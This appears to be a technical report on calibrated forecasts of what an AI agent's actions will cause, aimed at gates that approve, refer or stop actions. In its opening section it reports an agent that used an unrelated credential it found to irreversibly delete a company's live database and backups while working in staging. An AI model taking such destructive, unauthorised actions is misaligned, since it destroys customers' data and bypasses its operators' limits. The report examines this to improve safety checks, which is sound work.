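# Calibrated predictions of what actions will do in situations an AI system has never seen

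## What a calibrated expectation about consequences is

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as running commands or moving a robot, and observes their results. It helps to estimate what an action will cause, and how likely each result is, before the action goes ahead. These estimates are calibrated if outcomes given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. One use for them is in a gate, a rule that lets an action proceed, refers it to a person or stops it. Gating is hardest in situations the agent has never encountered, because past data are of little help there.

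In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. On April 24 the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes do not reach customers. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent hit a credential problem, found a digital key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also wiped the backups.

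The company's founder, Jer Crane, said it had lost three months of reservations, along with new customer sign-ups, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report. Railway later restored the data. Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Live Science cautions that a model generates such a reply from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the reply is weak evidence about what led to the command. None of these accounts mentions an estimate made before the command ran, so we can't tell whether the agent's expectation was badly calibrated, or whether it had one at all.

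### A distribution over outcomes

The missing estimate is a probability distribution over outcomes, written P(o | s, a), where s is the state of the system before the action, a is the action, and o is a possible outcome. For the PocketOS command, the possible outcomes might be that only test data disappears, that live data disappears but Railway can restore it, or that live data disappears permanently. Their probabilities sum to one. Another action in the same state, such as asking Crane for a working credential, has its own distribution.

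An agent seldom sees the whole state, so it bases its estimate on the history of what it has seen. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimate for software as a prediction of the "blast set", the components that a proposed code change will break, given that history. The blast set can include components that the agent itself will not observe. A change can pass every test in the agent's own repository while a service that depends on it fails elsewhere, so a perfect forecast of the agent's next screen of output could miss all of the damage.

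Predicting only the most likely outcome would also leave out information needed to choose between actions. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who can ask $90, which the buyer accepts with probability 0.6, or $80, which the buyer accepts with probability 0.9. Acceptance is the most likely response to either offer, so a seller who predicted only that response would ask $90. Yet the expected revenue is $54 at the higher price and $72 at the lower. The probabilities matter even more for a deletion, because the unlikely outcome may be the only one worth worrying about.

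A prediction "given an action" should describe what happens if the agent takes that action, which can differ from what happened when others chose to take it. Suppose a company's logs show that volume deletions almost never do harm, because the engineers who ran them had checked first. The agent needs to know what follows if it deletes this volume now, without the check. Causal theorists call this an intervention. Su and colleagues measure the effects of interventions by restoring a software system to a saved state and executing several candidate changes from that state, so that any difference in breakage comes from the change. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a remedy for predictors that treat an action as just another input. The planner uses the model to predict the next observation with no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues the simulation from there.

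Two other quantities are also called confidence. Confidence in an answer is the probability that a statement is correct, such as "a staging volume belongs to staging alone". An agent might rightly put this at 95% and still have no estimate of what deleting the volume would do in the other 5% of cases. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence of finishing a task as the probability, given the history so far, that the whole episode ends with the agent solving the task. If the test for success checks only whether the credential error is gone, an agent that clears the error by destroying a customer database succeeds, and a high confidence of finishing was correct.

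### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent proposes 20 commands, and 8 of them would damage live data. The base rate of damage is 40%, which is its frequency across all the cases. Three predictors each give a probability of damage for every command. Predictor A gives 40% every time. Predictor B gives 10% to ten commands, one of which is damaging, and 70% to the other ten, seven of which are damaging. Predictor C sorts the commands into the same two groups but gives 0% to the first and 30% to the second.

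| Predictor | Probability of damage | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 10% or 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 0% or 30% | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.81 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of similar predictions. For C the gap is 0.10 in one group and 0.40 in the other, so its ECE is 0.25. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for damage and 0 for none; lower is better. In B's 10% group, the damaging command adds 0.81 and the nine harmless ones add 0.01 each, for a total of 0.90. The 70% group adds 2.1, which brings the sum to 3.0. Dividing by the 20 commands gives B a Brier score of 0.15.

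Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to positive cases (here, damaging commands) than to negative ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen damaging command is given a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. B and C rank the commands in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

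Predictor A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that this holds for any predictor that always states the base rate. Calibration requires that, among all the cases with a given stated probability, the outcome occurs at that rate. When every case has the same stated probability, the rate among them is the base rate. The exact conditional probability, which is the best possible forecast from the available information, is also calibrated, so calibration alone does not distinguish the most informative predictor from a completely uninformative one.

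For a gate the difference is decisive. If the gate stops every command with a probability of damage above 50%, predictor A lets all 20 through, including the 8 damaging ones. Lower the threshold to 35% and the same predictor blocks all 20. No threshold will make it tell a safe command from a dangerous one. With B, the 50% gate stops ten commands and lets one damaging command slip by. (Where the threshold belongs depends on what each kind of mistake costs.)

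Predictor C fails differently, because it is overconfident. Its implied probabilities of a safe result are 100% and 70%, but the observed rates are 90% and 30%, and the 50% gate again lets everything through. Unlike A, C can be fixed by relabelling its predictions. Anyone with a record of outcomes can replace its 0% with 10% and its 30% with 70%, which turns C into B.

The Brier score combines the two qualities, which is why A and C score almost the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) cites a 1973 decomposition that separates them. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating high-risk from low-risk cases, plus a term that depends only on the base rate and equals 0.24 here. Predictor A has no penalty and no reward. Predictor C has a penalty of 0.085 and a reward of 0.09, and B has the same reward with no penalty.

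Lin and colleagues also warn that ECE depends on how the analyst groups the predictions, and that different groupings can change which method looks best. Small samples also add noise. Even if each of ten independent commands has exactly a 70% chance of causing damage, exactly seven will cause damage only about 27% of the time. A real test of this size would therefore produce the zeros in the table only by luck.

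### Uncertainty from ignorance and from chance

More evidence could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) builds the same division into a theory of how an agent revises its causal beliefs. In this theory, the agent does not know which causal model of the world is true, and even under the true model some variables take new random values each period.

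A single probability doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge or from chance. Suppose two models of Railway's storage fit everything the agent has seen equally well. If the deletion is certain to destroy live data under one model and certain not to under the other, the averaged forecast is 50%. The averaged forecast is also 50% if both models give a probability of 50% because the result depends on a random process inside the server.

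Lin and colleagues give the standard formula for distinguishing the two situations. Total entropy, a measure of how spread out the averaged forecast is, equals the average entropy of the individual models plus a term for how much they disagree. Total entropy is one bit in both situations. In the storage example, the whole bit comes from disagreement between the two models, so it is epistemic. In the random-server example, the whole bit comes from the average entropy of the individual models, so it is aleatoric.

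The distinction matters because a lookup can resolve only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. Whether the PocketOS volume also served the live system was already a fact, and anyone could have checked it. But which kind an uncertainty belongs to depends on the information available to the predictor. Su and colleagues point out that any predictor working only from an extracted map of a system's dependencies has a minimum error rate, because systems with identical maps can break differently. A predictor that has only the map must treat that variation as chance, though running the affected component would resolve it.

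### Four kinds of novelty

Simeone describes calibration, for a yes-or-no state, as a property of the joint distribution of predictions and true states. A test on old cases therefore measures a predictor's calibration on that population of cases, and gives little evidence about its calibration on a different one. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it now encounters. For an agent's actions, it is useful to separate four kinds of novelty, because calibration fails differently in each.

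*Unfamiliar inputs.* The rules stay the same, but the agent meets states or actions that were rare or absent in the old data. Suppose that of predictor B's ten commands at 10%, eight were edits to a test file, which never do damage, and two were volume deletions, one of which did. The 10% was right for that mixture. If the agent moves to a job made up entirely of such deletions, predictor B still gives 10%, but half of them do damage. A predictor that had the exact probability for each kind of command would stay calibrated when the mixture changed. An overall calibration score can't show whether a predictor has these probabilities, and for commands absent from the old data there are no outcomes to check against.

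*Familiar parts in new combinations.* An agent may know each step of a plan well but never have seen the steps together. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to prove that calibrated forecasts for each step don't guarantee a calibrated forecast for the whole plan. In the example, two steps each succeed only if the same fair coin lands heads. A 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two forecasts gives 25% for the pair, but both steps succeed together 50% of the time. If the second step needs tails instead, the forecast for each step is still 50%, but the two never succeed together.

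The error grows with the length of the plan. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed about 60% of the time if they are independent, but the true figure can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the failures overlap. Lin and colleagues found that step errors were coupled in traces from four models, with runs of up to 50 steps. The PocketOS deletion was somewhat similar in that it combined things that are ordinary on their own. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, which is harmless, and deleting a test volume is also routine.

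*Changed rules of the environment.* P(o | s, a) can change even when the state and the action look exactly as before. This happened at Railway within days of the accident. Until then, a volume deletion sent through the programming interface took effect at once and the user could not undo it, while a deletion made through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog. Railway then gave the programming interface the same 48-hour window. A predictor calibrated on the old interface now overstates the risk of permanent loss. If the rules changed in the opposite direction, it would understate the risk, and the command would look the same. More data from before the change would not help, because those data describe the old rules. The theory of Halpern and colleagues does not cover this case,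 since it assumes that the true causal model stays fixed over time.

A probability distribution covers a list of outcomes, and any outcome not on the list implicitly gets zero probability. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a story from colonial India, where a governor paid a bounty for dead cobras. Residents began to breed the snakes for the money, many escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. None of the causal models the governor had considered could explain the result. Their theory includes a rule for revising beliefs after such a surprise, but until then the agent acts on its original beliefs and does not anticipate a surprise. Calibration measures do not detect missing outcomes, because they score only the events that someone thought to forecast.

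One partial remedy is to reserve some probability for "anything else". The model from Pham and colleagues can do this by including a leftover category alongside the responses it describes. To create its training data, they ran each action 50 times from the same saved state, grouped the replies, and put those outside the largest groups into the leftover category. The category's probability therefore comes only from replies that appeared in simulation. A response with a true probability of 2% has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 50 runs, and a response that the simulator cannot produce will never appear.

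## Uncertainty estimates from neural networks on unfamiliar inputs

A network's forecast could still help a gate on an input unlike its training data if the network became less confident, because the gate could then refer the case to a person. Several methods try to lower a network's confidence on such inputs. Researchers have tested them mostly on networks that label images and text or predict a physical quantity, and much less on networks that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. Networks of the same kind can fail in the same ways when they predict consequences.

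### Temperature scaling and dropout

A neural network classifier computes a score, or logit, for each possible outcome. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the probabilities networks assign to their predictions had become overconfident as networks grew. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. They suggest that a network that already labels almost all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence.

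Temperature scaling recalibrates a network's probabilities by dividing every logit by the same number T before the softmax. An engineer picks the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, scaling leaves the most likely outcome unchanged, so it cannot reduce accuracy.

Suppose two outcomes have logits of 4 and 0. The softmax gives the first outcome a probability of 98%, and temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers this to 88%. T stays at 2 for every later input, so if an unfamiliar input produces logits of 12 and 0, the scaled probability is 99.8%. Temperature scaling therefore gives more uncertainty on a new input only if the logits happen to be closer together. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples used to fit T and the later cases come from the same distribution.

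Ordinary training does not push the logits together far from the data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, show how a softmax can give near-certainty there. Their alternative uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. They leave it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network S times, and compute the mean and variance of the answers y₁, …, y_S:

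mean = (1/S) Σ y_s

variance = c + (1/S) Σ y_s² − mean²

The constant c represents noise in the data and does not depend on the input, so the variance rises on a new input only if switching off different units changes the answer. Gal and Ghahramani prove that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which would weight every possible setting of the network by how well it explains the data. They tried it on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. For a date far beyond the training data, an ordinary network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With dropout left on, the prediction was still absurd, but the large variance indicated that it was unreliable.

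### Ensembles and distance-aware networks

To make a deep ensemble, an engineer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their forecasts. If the M members give the distributions p₁, …, p_M, with average p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + D

where H is entropy. This is the split of total entropy from the example of the two storage models, with trained networks in place of causal models. The expected entropy, (1/M) Σ H(p_m), serves as the aleatoric estimate and the disagreement D as the epistemic one. If one member gives a 90% chance of damage and another gives 10%, the average is 50%. The total entropy is then 1 bit, of which 0.47 is expected entropy and 0.53 is disagreement. On a new input, D rises if the members extrapolate differently. (Ensembles of world models, which predict what follows an action, use disagreement in much the same way.)

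Distance-aware networks try to measure directly how far an input lies from the training data, and they need only one pass. The main obstacle is feature collapse, which Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe. A network trained to separate classes can discard any information that does not help with that task. An unfamiliar input may then end up with the same internal features as a familiar one. To prevent this, designers constrain the features f(x) so that, for any two inputs x and x′,

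L₁ · |x − x′| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L₂ · |x − x′|

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart in feature space, and the upper bound stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. The methods differ in how they use the features. SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. DUQ measures the distance from the input's features to the nearest class centre. DDU estimates how dense the training examples are around the input's features.

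Postels and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested how well each uncertainty score separated correct from incorrect predictions on corrupted copies. They call this calibration, but this report calls it discrimination. Dropout had an AUROC of 0.87, ensembles 0.85, SNGP 0.83, the entropy of an ordinary softmax 0.78, and DDU 0.67. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, DDU dropped to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, while the ordinary softmax scored 0.85. The distance-aware methods were still competitive at detecting foreign images. However, a gate mainly has to catch wrong predictions, and a score that detects unusual inputs may not do that well.

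### Tests under increasing shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an influential early test of calibration under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained networks on clean data and tested them on increasingly altered data. For the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits, tested a text classifier on newsgroup topics missing from its training data, and scrambled features in 37 million online advertising records. They compared methods for estimating uncertainty, including plain softmax, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight.

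Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the inputs shifted further from the training data. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across all the corrupted versions of each image set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
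| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling did almost as well as an ensemble on a typical CIFAR-10 corruption but fell well behind on the worst ones. Ensembles degraded least overall, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, which suggests that the ensembles' advantage does not come from size alone.

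Ensembles were not best on every test. Variational inference was best on the shifted digits, and dropout had a lower ECE than ensembles on the advertising data, where temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than the unmodified network. Ovadia and colleagues also tested classifiers of bacterial DNA on a mixture of known and unknown bacteria. Fewer than 65% of the best method's predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct, so a gate that let them all proceed would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

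Artificial blur may poorly represent the changes a deployed system encounters. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested networks on real changes from the WILDS collection, including wildlife cameras in new places, satellite images from later years, and product reviews by new reviewers. Among convolutional networks, which are designed for images, ensembles were more accurate and usually less overconfident than single networks. But where single networks were already fairly well calibrated, ensembles tended to be underconfident, because averaging lowered confidence even when it was not too high.

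Ensembles gave no benefit when Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They suspect that the ensemble members end up at nearly the same solution because they all start from the same pretrained weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because their ensembles of convolutional networks also started from shared pretrained weights and did help. The failure may be specific to DistilBERT, the only language model they tested.

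A different practical problem with dropout is that the right layers to apply it to depend on how the inputs have changed. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested dropout on images of traffic in bad weather and found that it can approximate an ensemble with less computation when the layers are well chosen. For rain, it worked best in the layers that detect visual features, while for fog and rare objects it worked best near the output. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect therefore can't choose the right layers in advance.

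The errors are larger when the new cases lie entirely outside the range of the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method was meant to give an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time. Intervals from deep ensembles contained it 96% of the time on familiar data and 91% when the new data were skewed but overlapped the training data. Under the hardest shifts, such as ships moving faster than any in the training data, this coverage fell to 60%. Across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, coverage under these shifts ranged from 40% to 75%.

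The ensembles' intervals still tended to be wider where the errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. Their ranking of risks was more reliable than their probabilities, much as with predictor C in the earlier table. But the relabelling that repaired predictor C needed a record of outcomes, which here would have to come from the new conditions. Tuning on old data was no substitute, because improvements on old data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under the hardest shifts.

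### Why ensemble members agree and are wrong

Suppose five simple networks predict whether deleting a storage volume will do damage. The input s is 1 if the volume also serves the live system and 0 if it does not. Each network computes

logit of damage = a + w · s

In every deletion in the training data, s was 0, and 2% of the deletions did damage. Training sets a to about −3.89, which corresponds to a 2% chance of damage. Each training update to w is proportional to s, so the networks keep their random starting values of w, which in this example are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

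Now the agent proposes to delete a shared volume, so s = 1. The five networks' estimates of the chance of damage range from 1.6% to 2.4%, with an average of 2% and a disagreement of about 0.0003 bits. If deleting a shared volume always destroys live data, all five estimates are badly wrong, and the disagreement between them is too small to indicate the error. Applying dropout to s would not help, since removing a term close to zero changes almost nothing.

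If the starting weights had been 20 times larger, the five forecasts would have run from 0.04% to 53%. That disagreement would look like a sensible warning, but the networks would have learned nothing more about shared volumes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear networks with more weights than training examples. The variance among the networks' predictions on a new input equals the square of the starting scale times a term for the part of the input that the training data do not cover. An engineer can therefore make the disagreement as large or small as they like by changing the starting scale.

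Larger networks can agree for a related reason. Many use units that output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, so the whole network extrapolates in straight lines far from the data. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the training data for simulated buildings stopped at 25% glazing. At 40% glazing the average heating load was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre, and an ensemble that continued the trend predicted 24.5. Straight-line extrapolation fails when the true curve bends, but ensemble members that continue similar lines will still agree. For yachts, whose resistance rises steeply beyond the speeds in the training data, the typical method's error grew 70-fold.

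### Separating ignorance from chance in practice

A gate that used the split between expected entropy and disagreement to choose between looking something up and accepting the risk would choose badly in the volume example, because the formula assigns nearly all of the average forecast's 0.14 bits of entropy to chance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position* that this problem is general. When a method for estimating uncertainty does not account for a model's bias, it overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

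Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also correlated in measurements on larger networks. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites an ImageNet ensemble in which the two were almost perfectly correlated. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used a separate method for each kind, and their rank correlation still reached 0.91 in one model. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) found a correlation of 0.985 in a pretrained network, against 0.312 in a network trained from scratch. That paper notes that some correlation may be genuine, because in some datasets the noisy cases are also the poorly understood ones.

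Other designs produce less correlated estimates. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation among the methods it compares on three datasets. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains a separate part of the network for each kind of uncertainty, and in one series of runs the correlation between the two estimates was about 0.2. In the same runs, however, the epistemic estimate's correlation with the model's errors was below 0.03. Separating the two estimates doesn't help a gate unless the epistemic one rises when the model is wrong.

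Using better data is a more promising approach. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) trains a model to predict pairs of independent outcomes from the same input. If seeing one outcome changes the model's forecast of the other, the model was uncertain about something that the first outcome revealed. With only one outcome per input, separating this uncertainty from randomness in the outcomes requires further assumptions. Logs of past actions usually have only one outcome each, but a simulator that can return to a saved state, like the one Pham and colleagues used, can supply the pairs.

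### When a network can detect that an input is unfamiliar

In the volume example, a distance-aware network could report high uncertainty because s = 1 never occurred in training, but only if someone has looked up s and supplied it as an input. At PocketOS, the agent said it had not checked whether the volume was shared. Without that fact, a dangerous deletion and a routine one can have identical inputs, and every method that works from the inputs must then treat them alike.

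Uncertainty estimates can fail even when few new inputs look unusual, as in a case from Lawal and colleagues. They trained models to correct a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian street, using readings from before December 2004, then applied them through the winter. At most 1.6% of the new readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input, so a search for unusual readings would have found few. But winter weather and sensor ageing had changed how the readings related to the true carbon monoxide level. The case therefore combines an unobserved cause with changed rules. From December to March, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained only 77% to 84% of the true values.

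Low confidence is ambiguous even when an input is visibly new. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of predictive uncertainty, explains that entropy has a fixed maximum, so familiar but noisy inputs can have the same score as unfamiliar ones. Disagreement among the M members of an ensemble also has a ceiling, log M, and it measures only conflict among hypotheses the ensemble already contains, so it does not register a hypothesis that no member represents.

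A method can also be too cautious to be useful. The Gaussian processes in the benchmark give wider intervals farther from the training data, but how quickly the intervals widen depends on a design choice that the training data cannot settle. With one common choice, the intervals on a ship-engine dataset covered every true value but were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. A gate this cautious would refer every unfamiliar action to a person. A form of conformal prediction was the only method in the benchmark whose coverage stayed close to 95% on most of the hard shifts, but it gave no usable interval for 98% of the cases beyond the training range.

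Young describes a situation in which more data of the same kind can never help. A hidden bit is 0 in half of all possible worlds and 1 in the other half. All the observations come from a region where outcomes are coin flips whatever the bit is. In a second region, the bit determines which of two outcomes has a 90% chance of occurring. The best forecast for the second region is 50%, which is calibrated across worlds and so passes a calibration test. But the epistemic uncertainty there is 0.53 bits, and observations from that region would quickly reduce it.

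Disagreement within an ensemble of eight networks trained on this problem did not show that the networks lacked information. All eight learned the same 50% forecast, and their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. A gate that treated the outcome as pure chance would not trigger a lookup, although looking in the right place would have resolved most of the uncertainty.

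### Whether broad pretraining solves the problem

One reply is that these experiments mostly use small networks with narrow training data. A large model pretrained on much of the internet has seen far more, so fewer inputs should be unfamiliar to it. Young's theory gives this some support, because it implies that ignorance about the relevant region eventually shrinks toward zero if even a small share of the training data comes from there. But the number of training examples needed in total is inversely proportional to that share. If one example in a million comes from the relevant region, the model needs on the order of a million examples before it learns much about that region.

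Experiments also give partial support. Seligmann and colleagues found that applying Bayesian methods to the last layers of pretrained networks substantially improved accuracy and calibration on shifted data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) tested models pretrained on captioned images. Its score, which depends on how densely familiar examples surround an input, had a perfect rank correlation in all nine shifted tests. For language models, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on one set of science questions and reports that its training method kept calibration effective on three other sets.

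The choice of method still mattered after pretraining. In the tests on captioned images, a simpler density estimate ranked sketches almost exactly backwards, and another method had a correlation near zero. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) found that estimators fitted to patterns in the training set were not very robust under distribution shift. Its remedy adjusts the estimator to a stream of new inputs, but an agent facing a single irreversible decision has no such stream. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points to similar limits on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen for being hard to classify.

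The reply is weakest for facts about a particular system. A broadly pretrained model's training data include many examples of volume deletions, staging environments and credential errors, so the PocketOS command would resemble what it was trained on. But those data are unlikely to record whether that volume also served the live database, and they cannot include a change Railway made to its deletion rules after training ended. A gate that flags unusual inputs could let such a command through because the command is ordinary.

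## Uncertainty in learned models of an environment

The networks in the previous section made one forecast per input, but an agent often has to judge a plan with many steps. It can do this with a world model, which predicts what follows a given action in a given state. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the term often means a learned distribution T̂(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′, together with a prediction of the reward (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). T̂ is P(o | s, a) with the next state as the outcome. (Language models can also serve as world models, and a later section covers tests of them.) To predict further ahead, a program feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next action, and repeats. Researchers call this simulated run a rollout.

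### How errors grow over a rollout

Suppose a quantity in the real system grows by 10% per step, while the model predicts 12%. The first prediction is 1.8% too high. After 20 steps the simulated quantity is 43% too high, because each later prediction starts from a state that is already wrong. In a system that settles back to a resting point after a disturbance, the errors can shrink instead. The wrong states may also be unlike any in the training data, and the model's next prediction is likely to be worse when they are. Testing one-step predictions on held-out data doesn't show how errors carry over between steps or how the model performs on these unfamiliar states, because every test starts from a real state.

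Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that a rollout of average predictions gives no sign of how far it has gone wrong. Their method, PETS, carries the uncertainty forward. It trains an ensemble of five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state, and for a state with one dimension its training loss is

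Σ_n [ (μ(s_n, a_n) − s_{n+1})² / σ²(s_n, a_n) + log σ²(s_n, a_n) ]

The first term penalizes an error more when the predicted variance is small, and the second penalizes a large variance everywhere. The variance therefore comes to represent aleatoric uncertainty, while differences between the networks represent epistemic uncertainty.

To score a plan, PETS makes P = 20 copies of the current state and assigns each copy to one of the networks. At every step it draws the copy's next state from that network's distribution. The score is the average reward over the copies, added up over the steps:

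score = Σ_t (1/P) Σ_p r(s_t^p, a_t)

PETS searches for a plan with a high score, executes only the first action, observes the real result and plans again. Replanning limits the build-up of errors, because every new rollout begins from an observed state. If each copy keeps the same network throughout, PETS can also separate aleatoric uncertainty, which is the average spread among copies that share a network, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the spread between the networks' average states.

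On a simulated running figure called half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than one standard method without a world model and 125 times fewer than another. A single network that predicted only one next state did worst in the comparison of designs. These results measure reward, so they do not show that the predicted distributions were calibrated. PETS scores a plan by its average reward across predicted futures, so a wide spread among them does not count against the plan. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance a network predicts takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data.

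### Why planning exploits the model's errors

Even a model with calibrated estimates can mislead a planner, because the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 10, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. An interval of 3.9 either side of the estimate then contains the true value for 95% of the plans. The highest estimate will be about 15 on average, but that plan is still worth 10, and its interval contains the true value only about 8% of the time. The effect weakens when the plans' true values differ by much more than the errors.

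A planner can also choose actions that nobody took while collecting the data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) note in *MOPO* that models become less accurate further from the data and that optimisation may exploit the inaccurate regions. A single large error in a plan's favour is enough to make the planner rank it first. An agent that keeps learning can try the plan, see the poor result and correct its model, but an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot. If the plan includes an irreversible action, the correction comes too late even for an agent that keeps learning.

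Calibration on held-out recorded data therefore doesn't establish calibration on the cases a search selects, which are the ones a gate has to handle. A relevant test would let the planner choose plans, then compare the predictions for those plans with what happens.

### MOPO and the penalty for uncertainty

MOPO trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed dataset and from rollouts in a learned model. To discourage the policy from exploiting errors, it replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

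r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this kind typically use disagreement between the networks for u.

For example, a delivery robot can take a familiar corridor or cross a wet floor that its data do not cover. The corridor has a predicted reward of 8 and a u of 0.5, and the wet floor has a predicted reward of 10 and a u of 3. Without a penalty, the robot crosses the wet floor. With λ = 1, the penalised rewards are 7.5 for the corridor and 7 for the wet floor, so the robot takes the corridor, as it does for any λ above 0.8. But if the networks had also given the wet floor a u of 0.5, the penalty would lower both rewards equally, and the robot would cross the wet floor for any λ.

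Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's penalised return in the model can't exceed its real return, provided that u is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. The overestimate of a policy's return comes from differences, at each simulated step, between the value of the predicted next state and the value of the real one. The penalty has to cover the largest difference possible. If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, this requires

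λ = γ · r_max / (1 − γ)

With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 would reduce the reward by 0.99, nearly the maximum reward. In practice the user picks λ by hand. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their u is not guaranteed to bound the model's error. Their u relies on the predicted variances that Chua and colleagues call arbitrary on unfamiliar inputs.

The penalty still helped in simulation. In one test, the data came from a half-cheetah running, and the new task rewarded jumping. MOPO averaged a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO, the unpenalised method it builds on, and 1,809 for the best run in the data. When a four-legged figure had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, MOPO averaged 2,531 and MBPO averaged 14. On a standard set of 12 datasets, MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO on 11. On the remaining dataset, MOPO scored 24, MBPO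 scored 56, and imitating the recorded actions scored 112.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

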